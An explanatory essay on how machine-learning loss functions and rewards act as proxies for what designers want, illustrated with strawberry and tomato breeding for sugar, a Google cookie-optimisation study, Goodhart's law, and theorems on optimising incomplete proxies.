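# Loss functions as proxies: why optimising a measurable target can miss what the designer wants

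## What a loss function is and what it stands in for

A loss function is a formula that scores how badly a machine-learning model does on a set of examples, and training adjusts the model to lower that score. The score almost never measures exactly what the designer wants. A plant breeder who uses a sugar meter to select for delicious strawberries has the same problem. Tasting the berries would take a panel an afternoon, and the tasters' palates would tire after a few dozen, while the meter needs only a drop of juice and a few seconds. So the breeder measures the fruit of a thousand seedlings, crosses the sweetest and repeats the process.

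The breeder wants fruit whose flavour people would like. The sugar reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the breeder optimises in place of flavour. Sweetness is part of what people like in a strawberry, so the early rounds of selection will probably improve the fruit. But if the fruit lost its aroma, no step in the procedure would reveal it. The designer of an AI system who relies on a loss function is in the same position, but the optimisation can run through millions of rounds in the time a strawberry plant takes to flower.

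### One step of training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers. The language models behind chatbots have billions of them, but one is enough to show how training works. Suppose the breeder wants to predict the score out of ten that a tasting panel would give a berry, and uses the rule "predicted score = w × sugar reading". The adjustable number is w, which starts at 0.5. For a berry with a sugar reading of 10, the rule predicts a score of 5, but the panel gave it a 7. A common loss for this kind of task is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual scores. Here it is (5 − 7)² = 4.

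Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, lowers the loss by using its slope, the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For the loss (10w − 7)², the slope is 2 × (10w − 7) × 10, which is −40 at w = 0.5. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. The procedure therefore raises w by the size of the slope times the step size, a small number that the designer picks. With a step size of 0.0025, w goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the prediction from 5 to 6, and the loss from 4 to 1. A second step takes w to 0.65 and the loss to 0.25. If the step size is too large, the loss may not fall. With a step size of 0.01, w would go from 0.5 to 0.9 and the prediction from 5 to 9, leaving the loss at 4, and the next step would return w to 0.5.

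With many berries, the procedure averages the loss over them, and with many adjustable numbers, it computes a slope for each and changes them all at once. The panel's opinion enters the calculation only as the number 7, so anything else the tasters thought about that berry has no effect on w.

### Why designers train on something other than the goal

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly as the model's adjustable numbers change, and that a computer can calculate for every example, quickly enough to repeat millions of times. Human judgement is too slow for this. Even a clear measure can fail to change smoothly, and the standard case is in classification, the task of sorting examples into categories.

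Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of mistakes a classifier makes, even when the designer wants few mistakes. Suppose a model outputs the probability that a berry in a photograph is ripe, and it gives a ripe berry a probability of 0.40, so its answer is "unripe". A small adjustment that raises the probability to 0.45 improves the model, but the answer is still "unripe" and the number of mistakes stays the same. That number falls by one only when the probability passes 0.5. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states that the derivative of such a count is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust the model.

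Designers therefore train classifiers on cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its correct label, and p is the probability the model gives to that label. A probability of 0.40 for the correct label gives a loss of −log 0.40, or about 0.92 (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 0.45 lowers the loss to about 0.80, so the loss now reflects the small improvement. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. Language models train on the same formula, with the next word of a text as the label. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call next-word prediction a "powerful, though far from perfect, proxy" for giving a sensible response to any prompt.

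A loss that replaces an awkward target in this way is a surrogate loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) points out that most learning algorithms rely on one. A body of mathematics addresses when the swap is safe. The classic guarantee is consistency, which means that as data grow without limit, a model that comes close to the lowest possible surrogate loss also comes close to the fewest possible mistakes. When there are two categories and the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1), the loss is consistent exactly when that function has a well-defined, negative slope at zero, a condition cross-entropy meets.

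That is reassuring, but the classic result assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Zhong derives bounds without those assumptions, but also finds settings where a large family of convex losses has no useful bound, such as classifiers that must withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs. The guarantee also covers only the number of mistakes. If selling a rotten berry is worse than throwing away a good one, a count that treats both mistakes alike is the wrong target, and a guarantee about surrogates cannot correct that.

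### The chain of substitutions

Between what people want and what a trained system does, there are usually four substitutions:

human judgement → chosen measure → loss → loss on a finite training set → behaviour of the trained model

Rudner and Toner use a coarser version with three levels. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, perhaps with penalties for slowness and for coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does. The finer chain is more useful for finding faults, because the remedy depends on which link has failed.

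A designer can choose a measure that is a poor substitute for what they want. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon wanted strong candidates and trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before, so resemblance to past hires stood in for strength. The tool reproduced the gender disparity in those hires and marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and optimising it better for the same target would have made this worse.

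Even when a measure captures what the designer wants, training a model on a different loss can worsen its results on that measure. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, studied mathematics problems where a checker can recognise a correct answer, so a model can try many times and needs to succeed only once. They trained a language model with cross-entropy on 12,000 problems and tested it after each of four passes through the data. Its success rate on a single try rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but its success rate within about 4,000 tries fell from 82.5% to 63.0%.

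Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many tries they get at each problem. Suppose one model is certain of its answers to two problems, but only one answer is right. It scores 50% however often it tries. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on both problems, so it scores 10% with one try but over 99% with fifty. Chen and colleagues found that training with cross-entropy made their model more like the first, as it grew steadily more confident in the answers it ranked highest, many of them wrong. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how people will use the model, which the formula for cross-entropy doesn't take into account.

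Overfitting, the most familiar problem in machine learning, arises because the designer wants a low loss on all the berries the model will ever be used on but can compute it only on the berries in the training set. At first, both losses fall together. Then the model starts to fit accidents of the sample, and the loss on new examples levels off and often climbs while the training loss keeps falling. Similarly, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten data points and swing wildly between them. Overfitting can be seen as a proxy problem like the breeder's, with the training loss as the proxy.

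*Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives a small example in which the model with the lower training loss makes more errors. Each question has three possible answers. Answers 1 and 2 are correct, and answer 3 is wrong. An expert chooses between the correct answers by coin toss, and the training data contain one expert answer per question. A model that copies the expert gives each correct answer a probability of 1/2, for a cross-entropy of 0.69. Another model gives 5/8 to whichever answer appears in the data, 1/8 to the other correct answer and 1/4 to the wrong one. Its cross-entropy on the training data is 0.47, so training selects it, even though it is wrong a quarter of the time. Its loss would average about 1.27 on fresh answers from the same expert, but training uses only the answers already collected.

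The same authors then changed the loss for real language models, adding a penalty for spreading probability over many possible next words. With the same data, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 49.1% to 58.2%. On simple programming tasks, a moderate penalty raised accuracy from 52.7% to 57.1%, but a heavy one removed most of that gain. Part of the lost accuracy therefore came from the original loss rather than the data, though the right strength for the penalty differed between tasks.

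Overfitting is easier to detect than the other faults in the chain. Designers set some examples aside, compute the loss on them during training, and stop when it begins to rise. Nobody has an equally easy way to check the chosen measure against human judgement.

A low training loss may not determine how a model behaves on new data. If all the ripe berries in the training photographs, and none of the unripe ones, lay on white trays, a model that detects trays would have the same training loss as one that detects ripeness. The two models would give different results in the field, where the berries are not on trays. Some researchers conclude that a loss need not express the goal, provided that the model it produces behaves well.

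### Three kinds of proxy

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes three ways a proxy can miss the goal, each of which can be illustrated with an example about strawberries.

A proxy may leave out some of what matters. Neth calls this a subset proxy. The sugar meter is one, because flavour also depends on acidity, aroma and texture, which the meter doesn't measure. A proxy may also include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. A breeder who measures sugar, acidity, aroma and texture and adds up the four scores has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a point of texture is worth as much as a point of aroma. Or the proxy may measure something that isn't part of the goal but tends to accompany it. Selecting berries by redness does this, if redder berries tend to be riper. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height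 alone.

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different repair. Adding an aroma measurement helps the breeder with the sugar meter. The breeder with four scores needs different weights, and more instruments would waste money. The breeder who selects for redness needs to know whether red berries will still be the ripe ones after ten generations of breeding for red.

How much harm a subset proxy does depends partly on where optimisation starts, as an example from Neth shows. Suppose people care about two things, x and y, and value their sum. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The best available outcome has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss of nearly a third if both started at 3, but a slight gain if both started at 2. Neth calls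 it proxy failure when maximising the proxy leads to a bad outcome, and there are theorems on when to expect it.

### Goodhart's law

The trouble with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and they began trying to do so through the quantity of money in the economy, which they could hope to manage. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked.

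The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the general principle in 1975. *Embedded Agency* quotes it as "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia lists Goodhart's paper on British monetary management in the volumes from its July 1975 conference in Sydney. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", came through Keith Hoskin's 1996 reformulation and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

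Goodhart seems to have been surprised by how widely the phrase spread. *Goodhart's law* (2018), which appears to be an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart posted on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The entry explains the breakdown largely by people's reactions, since a target gives those it affects a reason to change what they do. Selection can also break the link when nothing reacts to the target, as with strawberries chosen for sweetness. Among ordinary berries, sugar may go with ripeness and ripeness with aroma, but the sweetest berry in ten thousand may be sweet for a reason other than ripeness.

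Neither wording includes the claim that the goal gets worse. A measure could become useless without the fruit becoming less tasty. The stronger claim holds only under certain conditions, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reviews attempts to state them mathematically.

### Reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by raising a reward instead of lowering a loss. The model tries something, receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A minus sign turns a reward into a loss, so a reward can miss what the designer wants in the same way a loss can. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the conversion takes one line of code, which sets the loss to minus the average of each response's log-probability times its "advantage", roughly how much better the response scored than expected.

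Designers use reward when they can score an outcome but cannot calculate the score's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This happens, for example, when a model writes a computer program by sampling words from its own probabilities and the program either passes its tests or fails them. Unlike cross-entropy, reward training does not need a correct answer to imitate, only a way to score the output. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the gradient in reward training is the cross-entropy gradient with each generated response weighted by its reward.

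Two objectives can use the same judgement of which answers are correct and still train a model differently. If a model solves a problem with probability p, ordinary reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards raises the average of p, while the counterpart of cross-entropy raises the average of log p. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the logarithm multiplies each problem's gradient by 1/p, so a problem the model solves one time in a hundred gets fifty times the multiplier of one it solves half the time. The paper's method approximates this by dividing by the number of successful attempts instead of the number of all attempts. On mathematics problems, with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, this change made repeated sampling up to twenty times as efficient as under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

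## Choosing a measure: sugar content and the taste of fruit

A breeder can check how well sugar readings predict flavour before using them to choose which plants to breed. Tasting fruit from a thousand seedlings takes too long, but tasting a hundred or so batches is manageable. The breeder measures the sugar in each batch, asks people to taste fruit from the same batch, and compares the readings with their scores. The designer of an AI system can check a candidate loss in the same way, by having people judge a few hundred outputs and comparing their judgements with the loss values. Plant scientists at the University of Florida have run this check on strawberries, tomatoes and blueberries, and found that sugar is a respectable proxy but leaves more than half of the variation in how much people like the fruit unexplained.

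### What sugar predicts in strawberries

For *Strawberry sweetness and consumer preference are enhanced by specific volatile compounds*, Fan, Hasing and colleagues (2021) collected 148 samples from 48 varieties and breeding lines over seven years. Panels of at least 100 consumers scored their liking for each sample from −100, the most intense disliking they had ever felt, to +100, the most intense liking. They also rated its sweetness, sourness, texture and strength of flavour. In other berries from the same batch, the researchers measured three sugars, two acids and 113 volatiles, the compounds that evaporate from a fruit and give it its aroma.

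Of all these chemicals, sucrose (table sugar) had the strongest correlation with liking, at 0.60, so it was the best choice for a breeder limited to one chemical. A correlation of 1 would mean that liking rises with sucrose in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation.

To find out how much of the difference between samples a measure accounts for, statisticians use R-squared:

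R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the panel's average score for a sample, ŷᵢ is the score a model predicts from the fruit's chemistry, and ȳ is the average over all samples. The upper sum adds up the model's squared errors, and the lower sum adds up the squared errors from guessing ȳ for every sample. Suppose four samples scored 10, 20, 30 and 40. Guessing 25 for each gives a total squared error of 500. A model that predicts 20, 10, 35 and 40 has a total of 225, so its R-squared is 1 − 225/500, or 0.55, and it is usually said to explain 55% of the variation. The model correctly identifies the best sample but reverses the order of the worst two.

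With a single measure and the best-fitting straight line, R-squared is the correlation squared, so sucrose alone explains 36% of the variation in liking. Fan and colleagues also fitted models to 90% of the samples and tested them on the other 10%. In the test samples, sugars and acids together explained 41% of the variation in sweetness and 30% of the variation in liking. Adding the volatiles raised these figures to as much as 69% and 55%. The 30% for sugars and acids is lower than the 36% for sucrose alone at least partly because the 36% was calculated on the same samples used to fit the line.

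Even the test figures may overstate how well the models would work for a breeder, who needs predictions for seedlings that nobody has tasted. The researchers split the samples at random, and they had harvested 33 of the varieties more than once, so a test sample could easily come from a variety that was also in the training data.

The best model still leaves 45% of the variation in liking unexplained. Texture, which the chemical measurements don't cover, probably accounts for some of that. The panel's liking for a berry's texture correlated with overall liking at 0.78, compared with 0.71 for sweetness, although people who enjoy a berry may rate everything about it more highly. The laboratory's method also could not measure furaneol, a compound with a caramel-like smell that Folta and Klee (2016), in *Sensory sacrifices when we mass-produce mass produce*, describe as central to strawberry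 flavour. Some of the remainder is noise that no measurement of the fruit could predict, because the berries in the laboratory were not the ones people ate, and different people, with different tastes, came to different sessions.

A breeder's sugar meter is a less direct measure of flavour than a laboratory test for sucrose, because it responds to everything dissolved in the juice, most of which is sugar. *Volatiles Influencing Sensory Attributes and Bayesian Modeling of the Soluble Solids–Sweetness Relationship* (Fan, Plotto and colleagues, 2021) compared such readings with the sweetness scores that a small trained panel gave to strawberries. A straight line fitted to the data reaches average sweetness at a reading of 7.5%, but the berries scatter around the line, so a higher reading does not guarantee above-average sweetness. The chance of above-average sweetness was 11% at a reading of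 6%, 50% at 7.5%, 80% at 8.6% and 86% at 9%. A berry with a reading of 9% had only a 29% chance of being in the sweetest tenth. The meter is therefore safer for discarding poor seedlings than for finding the best one.

### Tomatoes and blueberries

A fruit's sugar content can be a poor guide to how sweet it tastes. The tomato variety 'Yellow Jelly Bean' contains about 4,500 milligrams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 'Matina' about 4,000, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chemistry Make Healthy Foods More Appealing?*, yet tasters rated 'Matina' about twice as sweet. A breeder who selected for sugar content alone would keep 'Yellow Jelly Bean'.

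Folta and Klee attribute the difference to certain volatiles, which 'Matina' has in larger amounts. When people chew, volatiles travel from the back of the mouth to the nose, and the brain combines the smell with signals from the tongue. People may learn to associate some aromas with sweet fruit, so that the aroma alone makes food taste sweeter. At a conference that the Smithsonian reporter attended, the audience ate fruit sweets with their noses pinched shut and then let go. About half of the hundred or so people raised their hands when asked whether the flavour and sweetness had roughly doubled.

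'Matina' was an outlier among the 66 varieties in the tasting, so the pair does not show how well sugar predicts liking in general. In *Metabolomic selection for enhanced fruit flavor*, Colantonio, Ferrão and colleagues divided the variation in panel scores among groups of chemicals. Sugars accounted for 43% of the variation in liking for tomatoes but only 18% for blueberries, while volatiles accounted for 42% and 56% respectively. A sugar meter would therefore be a fair guide to tomatoes but a poor guide to blueberries, and a breeder could learn this only by asking people to taste both.

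These shares describe how well chemistry fits scores that the researchers already had, and the fit left little unexplained. Predicting unseen scores was harder. When the same group trained models on nine-tenths of the samples and predicted the rest, the best method's predictions had correlations of 0.62 to 0.87 with the panel's ratings, depending on the fruit and the quality being rated. Squaring these correlations gives shares of 38% to 76%.

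The group also tried a more remote proxy, the plant's DNA. Across 70 tomato varieties, predictions of liking based on the fruit's chemistry had a correlation of 0.45 with the panel's ratings. Predictions based on DNA markers had a correlation of −0.11 and were useless. The sample was small for this method, and a plant's genes, unlike its fruit's chemistry, don't reflect the weather in which the fruit ripened.

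Chemical measurements appeal to breeders because a panel can usually taste only four to six samples a day. The Florida programmes therefore hold most of their tastings late in the breeding process, when the genetic variants that give the best flavour may already be gone. A chemical profile can cost a tenth as much as a tasting, so breeders could use one much earlier. However, *Byte Test* (2022), an article in the University of Florida's research magazine *Explore*, notes that the group's model doesn't account for texture, appearance or cultural influences on taste, and that it won't replace tasting.

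### What growers are paid for

For most of the past century, breeders selected fruit for yield, size, disease resistance and the ability to survive shipping. Flavour was complicated and expensive to measure, so they gave it lower priority. Folta and Klee explain that breeders never intended to make fruit bland.

In *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor*, Tieman, Zhu and colleagues found that modern commercial tomatoes have substantially less flavour than heirlooms, the older varieties that gardeners still grow. In FoodNavigator's *Make tomatoes tasty again* (2017), co-author Sanwen Huang said the levels of 13 chemicals had fallen significantly, and blamed years of selection for traits such as yield, weight and disease resistance. The age of a variety is not a reliable proxy for flavour either. In *The Chemical Interactions Underlying Tomato Flavor Preferences*, Tieman, Bliss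 and colleagues (2012) found that some heirlooms scored well below supermarket tomatoes in a tasting.

Part of the decline comes from a mutation that breeders took up early in the twentieth century because it gives evenly red fruit. Without it, a tomato ripens from the bottom up and keeps a dark green patch around the stem, which makes it look unripe. Kaur, Abugu and Tieman (2023), in *The dissection of tomato flavor*, report that virtually all modern commercial varieties carry the mutation. It disables a gene that controls the build-up of chlorophyll in the fruit. The tomato then has fewer chloroplasts, the structures in which plants make sugar from light, and ends up with less sugar and fewer carotenoids, the pigments from which some of its aroma comes. By selecting for a ripe appearance, breeders also reduced the tomato's flavour.

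The growers succeeded by their own standard, which was yield. Buyers pay most of them by the pound, as Harry Klee, a co-author of several of these studies, told Smithsonian magazine. A grower who switched to sweeter fruit would usually have less to sell. In Florida's strawberry breeding stock, sugar and yield trade off genetically, and Fan and colleagues expect breeding for more sugar to reduce the harvest. In peaches, more sugar goes with slower development and lighter fruit. *Enhancing tomato quality, high sugar content and GABA accumulation* describes tomatoes gene-edited to raise sugar, which yielded significantly less. Growing high-sugar tomatoes by ordinary means takes a lot of fertiliser and labour.

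Breeders may be able to weaken this trade-off. *Managing Trait Trade-Offs in Tomato Breeding Through Genome Editing* argues that more sugar need not always mean smaller fruit or a smaller crop, and identifies a pair of related genes as a way to change the relationship. Breeders could also make fruit taste sweeter by increasing its aroma compounds, or volatiles. These occur at concentrations a thousand to a million times lower than sugars, so a plant could make more of them with little loss of yield. A breeder who relies on a sugar meter gives up more yield for sweeter-tasting fruit, and can't tell from the readings that aroma offers an alternative.

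### Measuring the judgement itself

Another option is to optimise people's ratings instead of the proxy. Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues did this with chocolate chip cookies at Google, and presented the study in 2017 as *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*. They tested 144 recipes, 90 at the company's Pittsburgh office and 54 at its headquarters in Mountain View, California.

A program called Vizier proposed the amounts of sugar, butter, salt, chocolate and other ingredients. Bakers made the cookies, and employees tasted and rated them. Vizier used the ratings to estimate how well any possible recipe would score and how uncertain each estimate was. It then proposed the recipes with the largest expected improvement. This method, Bayesian optimisation, suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or money.

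The classic Toll House recipe uses 315 grams of sugar for 167 grams of flour. With the same amount of flour, the best-rated recipe in Pittsburgh had 108 grams of sugar and the best-rated one in Mountain View had 127. The recipes that ranked highest in Vizier's final estimates had 262 and 90 grams. All four had less sugar than the Toll House recipe, so anyone who had used sweetness as a proxy for a good cookie would have moved away from them.

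The exact amounts of sugar are less reliable than the direction of the result. The two Pittsburgh figures are so far apart that either 90 recipes were too few to find the best amount, or the tasters liked two quite different cookies. The Mountain View figure, 90 grams, was the lowest amount the experiment allowed, so the best cookie there might have had even less sugar.

Ratings took a lot of work to collect. The bakers scooped more than 100,000 cookies to test 144 recipes, and people in Mountain View returned only about seven ratings for every hundred cookies served.

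The ratings were also an imperfect record of what people thought. Two tasters complained on the first day that a five-point scale was too coarse, and the researchers changed it to seven points. In Pittsburgh, people compared each cookie with a standard one and ate about 13 half-cookies each. In Mountain View, they picked up a cookie with lunch and rated it on a scale from "Unpleasant" to "Nearly the best chocolate chip cookie I've ever had". The researchers suspected that the ideal amount of sugar might depend on how tired and hungry the tasters were.

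Vizier's top recipe also differed between the two sites. In Pittsburgh it had a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne pepper, and in Mountain View it had almost none. The people, the occasion and the baking all differed too, since the Mountain View kitchens refrigerated the dough overnight, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Even within one site, the average hid the fact that many tasters liked cayenne and others did not. If half the tasters give a cookie 7 and half give it 3, its average is the same as that of a cookie everybody rates 5. The researchers considered this a limitation of their design and suggested personalised recipes. Averages can also hide differences in what people like about fruit. *Determining the primary drivers of liking to predict consumers acceptance* sorted people who tasted peaches and nectarines into three groups. Sweetness was the main influence on liking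 in two groups. In the third, the main influence was aromas that tasters described as grassy, like green fruit, or like the stone. A breeder who followed the average could easily overlook the third group.

Chefs also helped with the optimisation. Google's food service insisted on the right to veto or edit recipes before serving the experimental cookies at lunch in Mountain View. The chefs changed some recipes, mostly early on, and the researchers recorded the edited versions in Vizier so that each rating matched the cookie people had eaten. Kochanski and colleagues considered the edits essential to the experiment's success there. Unlike ratings, the chefs' judgement could rule out an unpleasant cookie before anyone had to taste it.

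Because of these costs, designers who want to optimise an AI system for human judgement often collect a limited number of ratings and train a model to predict the rest, so the system is again optimised for a proxy.

### Questions to ask of any proxy

A designer considering a measure should know how closely it tracks people's judgement on examples that weren't used to choose it. An R-squared of 30% alone doesn't show whether the measure is poor or the judges disagree with one another. Having two separate panels score the same samples helps to tell which. If the panels' scores match closely, the measure is poor.

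The answer also depends on which samples the designer tested. Pacheco-Ruiz, Postacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Metabolomic phenotyping reveals the GxExS blind spot in berry fruit quality breeding*, searched the literature from 2020 to 2026 and found no chemical model of berry quality validated in an independent breeding programme. In their own European trials, the strawberry variety 'Clery' ranked first in Poland, but 'Gariguette' ranked first in Germany and France. They regard sucrose as an unreliable target unless breeders test it in several places and seasons. The samples' range of sweetness matters too. Only 8.2% of the Florida strawberry samples were as sweet as the tasters wanted, so more sweetness would probably have pleased them. But in an experiment with glucose solutions that Fan and colleagues cite, liking rose with concentration only up to a point. A designer who tests only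 ordinary strawberries cannot tell how sweet they could become before liking stopped rising.

The cases where a measure differs most from the judges' ratings help show what it omits. 'Matina' and 'Yellow Jelly Bean' are such a case, and comparing their chemistry points directly to aroma. An average over all varieties would show only that sugar is an imperfect guide.

A measure may also accompany a quality without causing it, and it takes an experiment, not just a correlation, to find out. Tieman and colleagues found that one aroma compound tracked the intensity of tomato flavour across varieties. They then suppressed a gene that tomatoes need to make that compound and its close relatives, the most abundant volatiles in the fruit. Levels of these compounds fell by about 98% or more, while sugars and acids stayed the same. Tasters could tell the altered tomatoes from ordinary ones but showed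 no significant preference. A breeder who selected for the compound would have changed the flavour without making people like it more.

Mutant tomatoes that lacked another group of volatiles, the aroma compounds derived from carotenoids, had normal amounts of sugar, but people found them less sweet and liked them less. A designer can test a loss similarly by changing only the feature it measures in a set of outputs and checking whether people's judgements change too.

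Sugar would pass such a test because it does make fruit taste sweeter, but even a real cause of quality can be a bad target. The correlation of 0.60 comes from a mixed collection of strawberries. A breeder would keep only the few with the highest sugar readings, and their sweetness may have little to do with ripeness or aroma. The correlation in unselected fruit therefore does not show how selection will affect taste. To find out, the breeder has to select for a generation or two and have tasters try the new fruit.

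## What happens when a proxy is optimised hard

A breeder who selects hard for sugar can end up with worse strawberries for two reasons. The plant may make the extra sugar from resources it would otherwise have used for aroma and firmness. Or the highest readings may come mostly from something other than the seedlings' quality, such as a dry week before the harvest or a smear on the meter. Either problem can do harm without the other, so competition for resources would still matter even if the meter were perfectly accurate.

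### Competition for a shared budget

Suppose a plant divides its resources between sugar x, aroma y and firmness z. None can fall below zero, and the resources used, x² + y² + z², cannot exceed 48 units. Because the amounts are squared, each further unit of a quality takes more resources than the last. Suppose people value the sum, x + y + z. The plant starts at (3, 3, 3), which is worth 9 and uses 27 of the 48 units of resources. The best possible plant is (4, 4, 4), worth 12.

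When a breeder selects for sugar alone, the plant's worth first rises from 9 to 11.48, because spare resources let sugar rise from 3 to about 5.48 while aroma and firmness stay at 3. After that, sugar can rise only if aroma or firmness falls. If these shrink equally, the plant is worth 10.90 when sugar reaches 6, and less than its starting worth once sugar passes 6.74. Selection ends with sugar at 6.93 and aroma and firmness at 0, so the plant is worth 6.93. The loss per unit of sugar gained is greatest near the end, where raising sugar from 6.80 to 6.93 removes a combined 1.88 units of aroma and firmness.

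Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showed that this kind of outcome does not depend on the particular numbers. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and increasing an included attribute raises the proxy. They proved in their first theorem that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state.

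Optimisation cannot settle on a plant with any aroma left, because a slightly less aromatic plant could turn the resources it saved into sugar and score higher on the proxy. Aroma is lost even if the proxy doesn't penalise it, because it uses resources and earns no score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. People value four things about it: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers optimise.

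The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), considers an optimiser that must keep the omitted attributes unchanged. The harm then disappears, because every gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal. In the plant example, selection would stop at (5.48, 3, 3), only slightly short of the best possible plant. But a breeder has to measure aroma to hold it constant, and a proxy usually omits an attribute because it is hard to measure.

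### When the goal ends up worse

The theorem about omitted attributes does not show that the result is bad, because if people cared very little about aroma and firmness, a plant with neither might be the best one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the set of states that the budget allows and that people value at or above that level is closed and bounded. Loosely, as *Avoiding the Midas Touch* puts it, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

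By their second theorem, if compactness holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes people's value below any given level. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the proviso may not hold. Aroma and firmness cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. As in Neth's two-feature example, a plant that starts low enough, such as at (2, 2, 2), would still gain from selection for sugar alone. So we can't conclude from compactness alone that a real case of proxy optimisation will end badly.

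The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any goal that has a worst possible value. The Florida panels scored fruit on a scale with a lower limit of −100, so liking measured this way cannot satisfy the condition. Yet breeding for sugar alone could ruin the fruit just as thoroughly as if the scale had no lower limit.

Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted attribute. Fully optimising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it must miss the best outcome when Minimal Balance holds. The plant example meets this condition because the best plant has aroma and firmness of 4.

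Optimising a proxy can miss the best outcome and still improve on the present one, so Neth also gives a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It holds when the proxy omits an attribute that is currently above its minimum, and losing that attribute completely would make things worse than they are now, whatever happened to the other attributes. If the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy is certain to leave people worse off than when they started.

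Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can occur without it. A plant with no aroma could have sugar and firmness of about 4.90 each, for a total of 9.80, which is higher than the starting plant's 9. A plant with no firmness could reach the same total. The starting plant therefore fails Actual Balance with sugar as the proxy, yet selection for sugar still lowers the total from 9 to 6.93. The condition covers the loss of only one omitted attribute at a time, whereas selection for sugar removes both. Comparing the starting plant with plants that lack both would have correctly predicted the harm.

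An advantage of Neth's conditions is that the people whose judgement defines the goal only need to rank outcomes. Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, and Actual Balance only on which are better than others. A panel that can rank strawberries but can't give them meaningful scores can still say whether either condition holds.

Neth also measures the damage in two ways. Compared with the best possible plant, selecting for sugar loses 12 − 6.93, or 5.07. Compared with the starting plant, it loses 2.07. The larger figure is what a breeder would gain by measuring everything that matters, so measuring aroma and firmness as well would be worthwhile if it cost less than 5.07 in the same units of value.

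All these results describe where optimisation ends, and Neth stresses that they do not show how soon the harm begins. In the plant example, the harm begins late. A breeder who stopped at any sugar level between 3 and 6.74, which is 97% of the maximum, would have better fruit than at the start.

### Selection on error

Now suppose that making sugar doesn't harm the plant, and the only problem is that the score measures a seedling's true worth inexactly. Each score is the seedling's true worth plus an error. The worth and the error each follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, so knowing a seedling's worth doesn't help predict its error.

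A seedling that scores 4 then has an expected worth of 2, because worth and error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average. A worth of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a worth of 0 with an error of 4, because on a bell curve two moderately unusual values are much more common than a single extreme one.

As the breeder chooses from more seedlings, the gap between the winner's score and its worth grows, but so does its worth, so the breeder will be disappointed but not harmed. The best-scoring seedling of ten has an average score of about 2.18 and an average worth of 1.09. For the best of a thousand, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29, and for the best of a million, they are 6.88 and 3.44. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that in the normal case picking the highest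 score remains the best strategy.

A noisier score slows the improvement without reversing it. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the expected worth would be only 0.4 at a score of 4, but it would still rise to 0.8 at a score of 8. Likewise, if sucrose and liking were jointly normal with their correlation of 0.60, the expected liking for a strawberry three standard deviations above average in sucrose would be 1.8 standard deviations above average.

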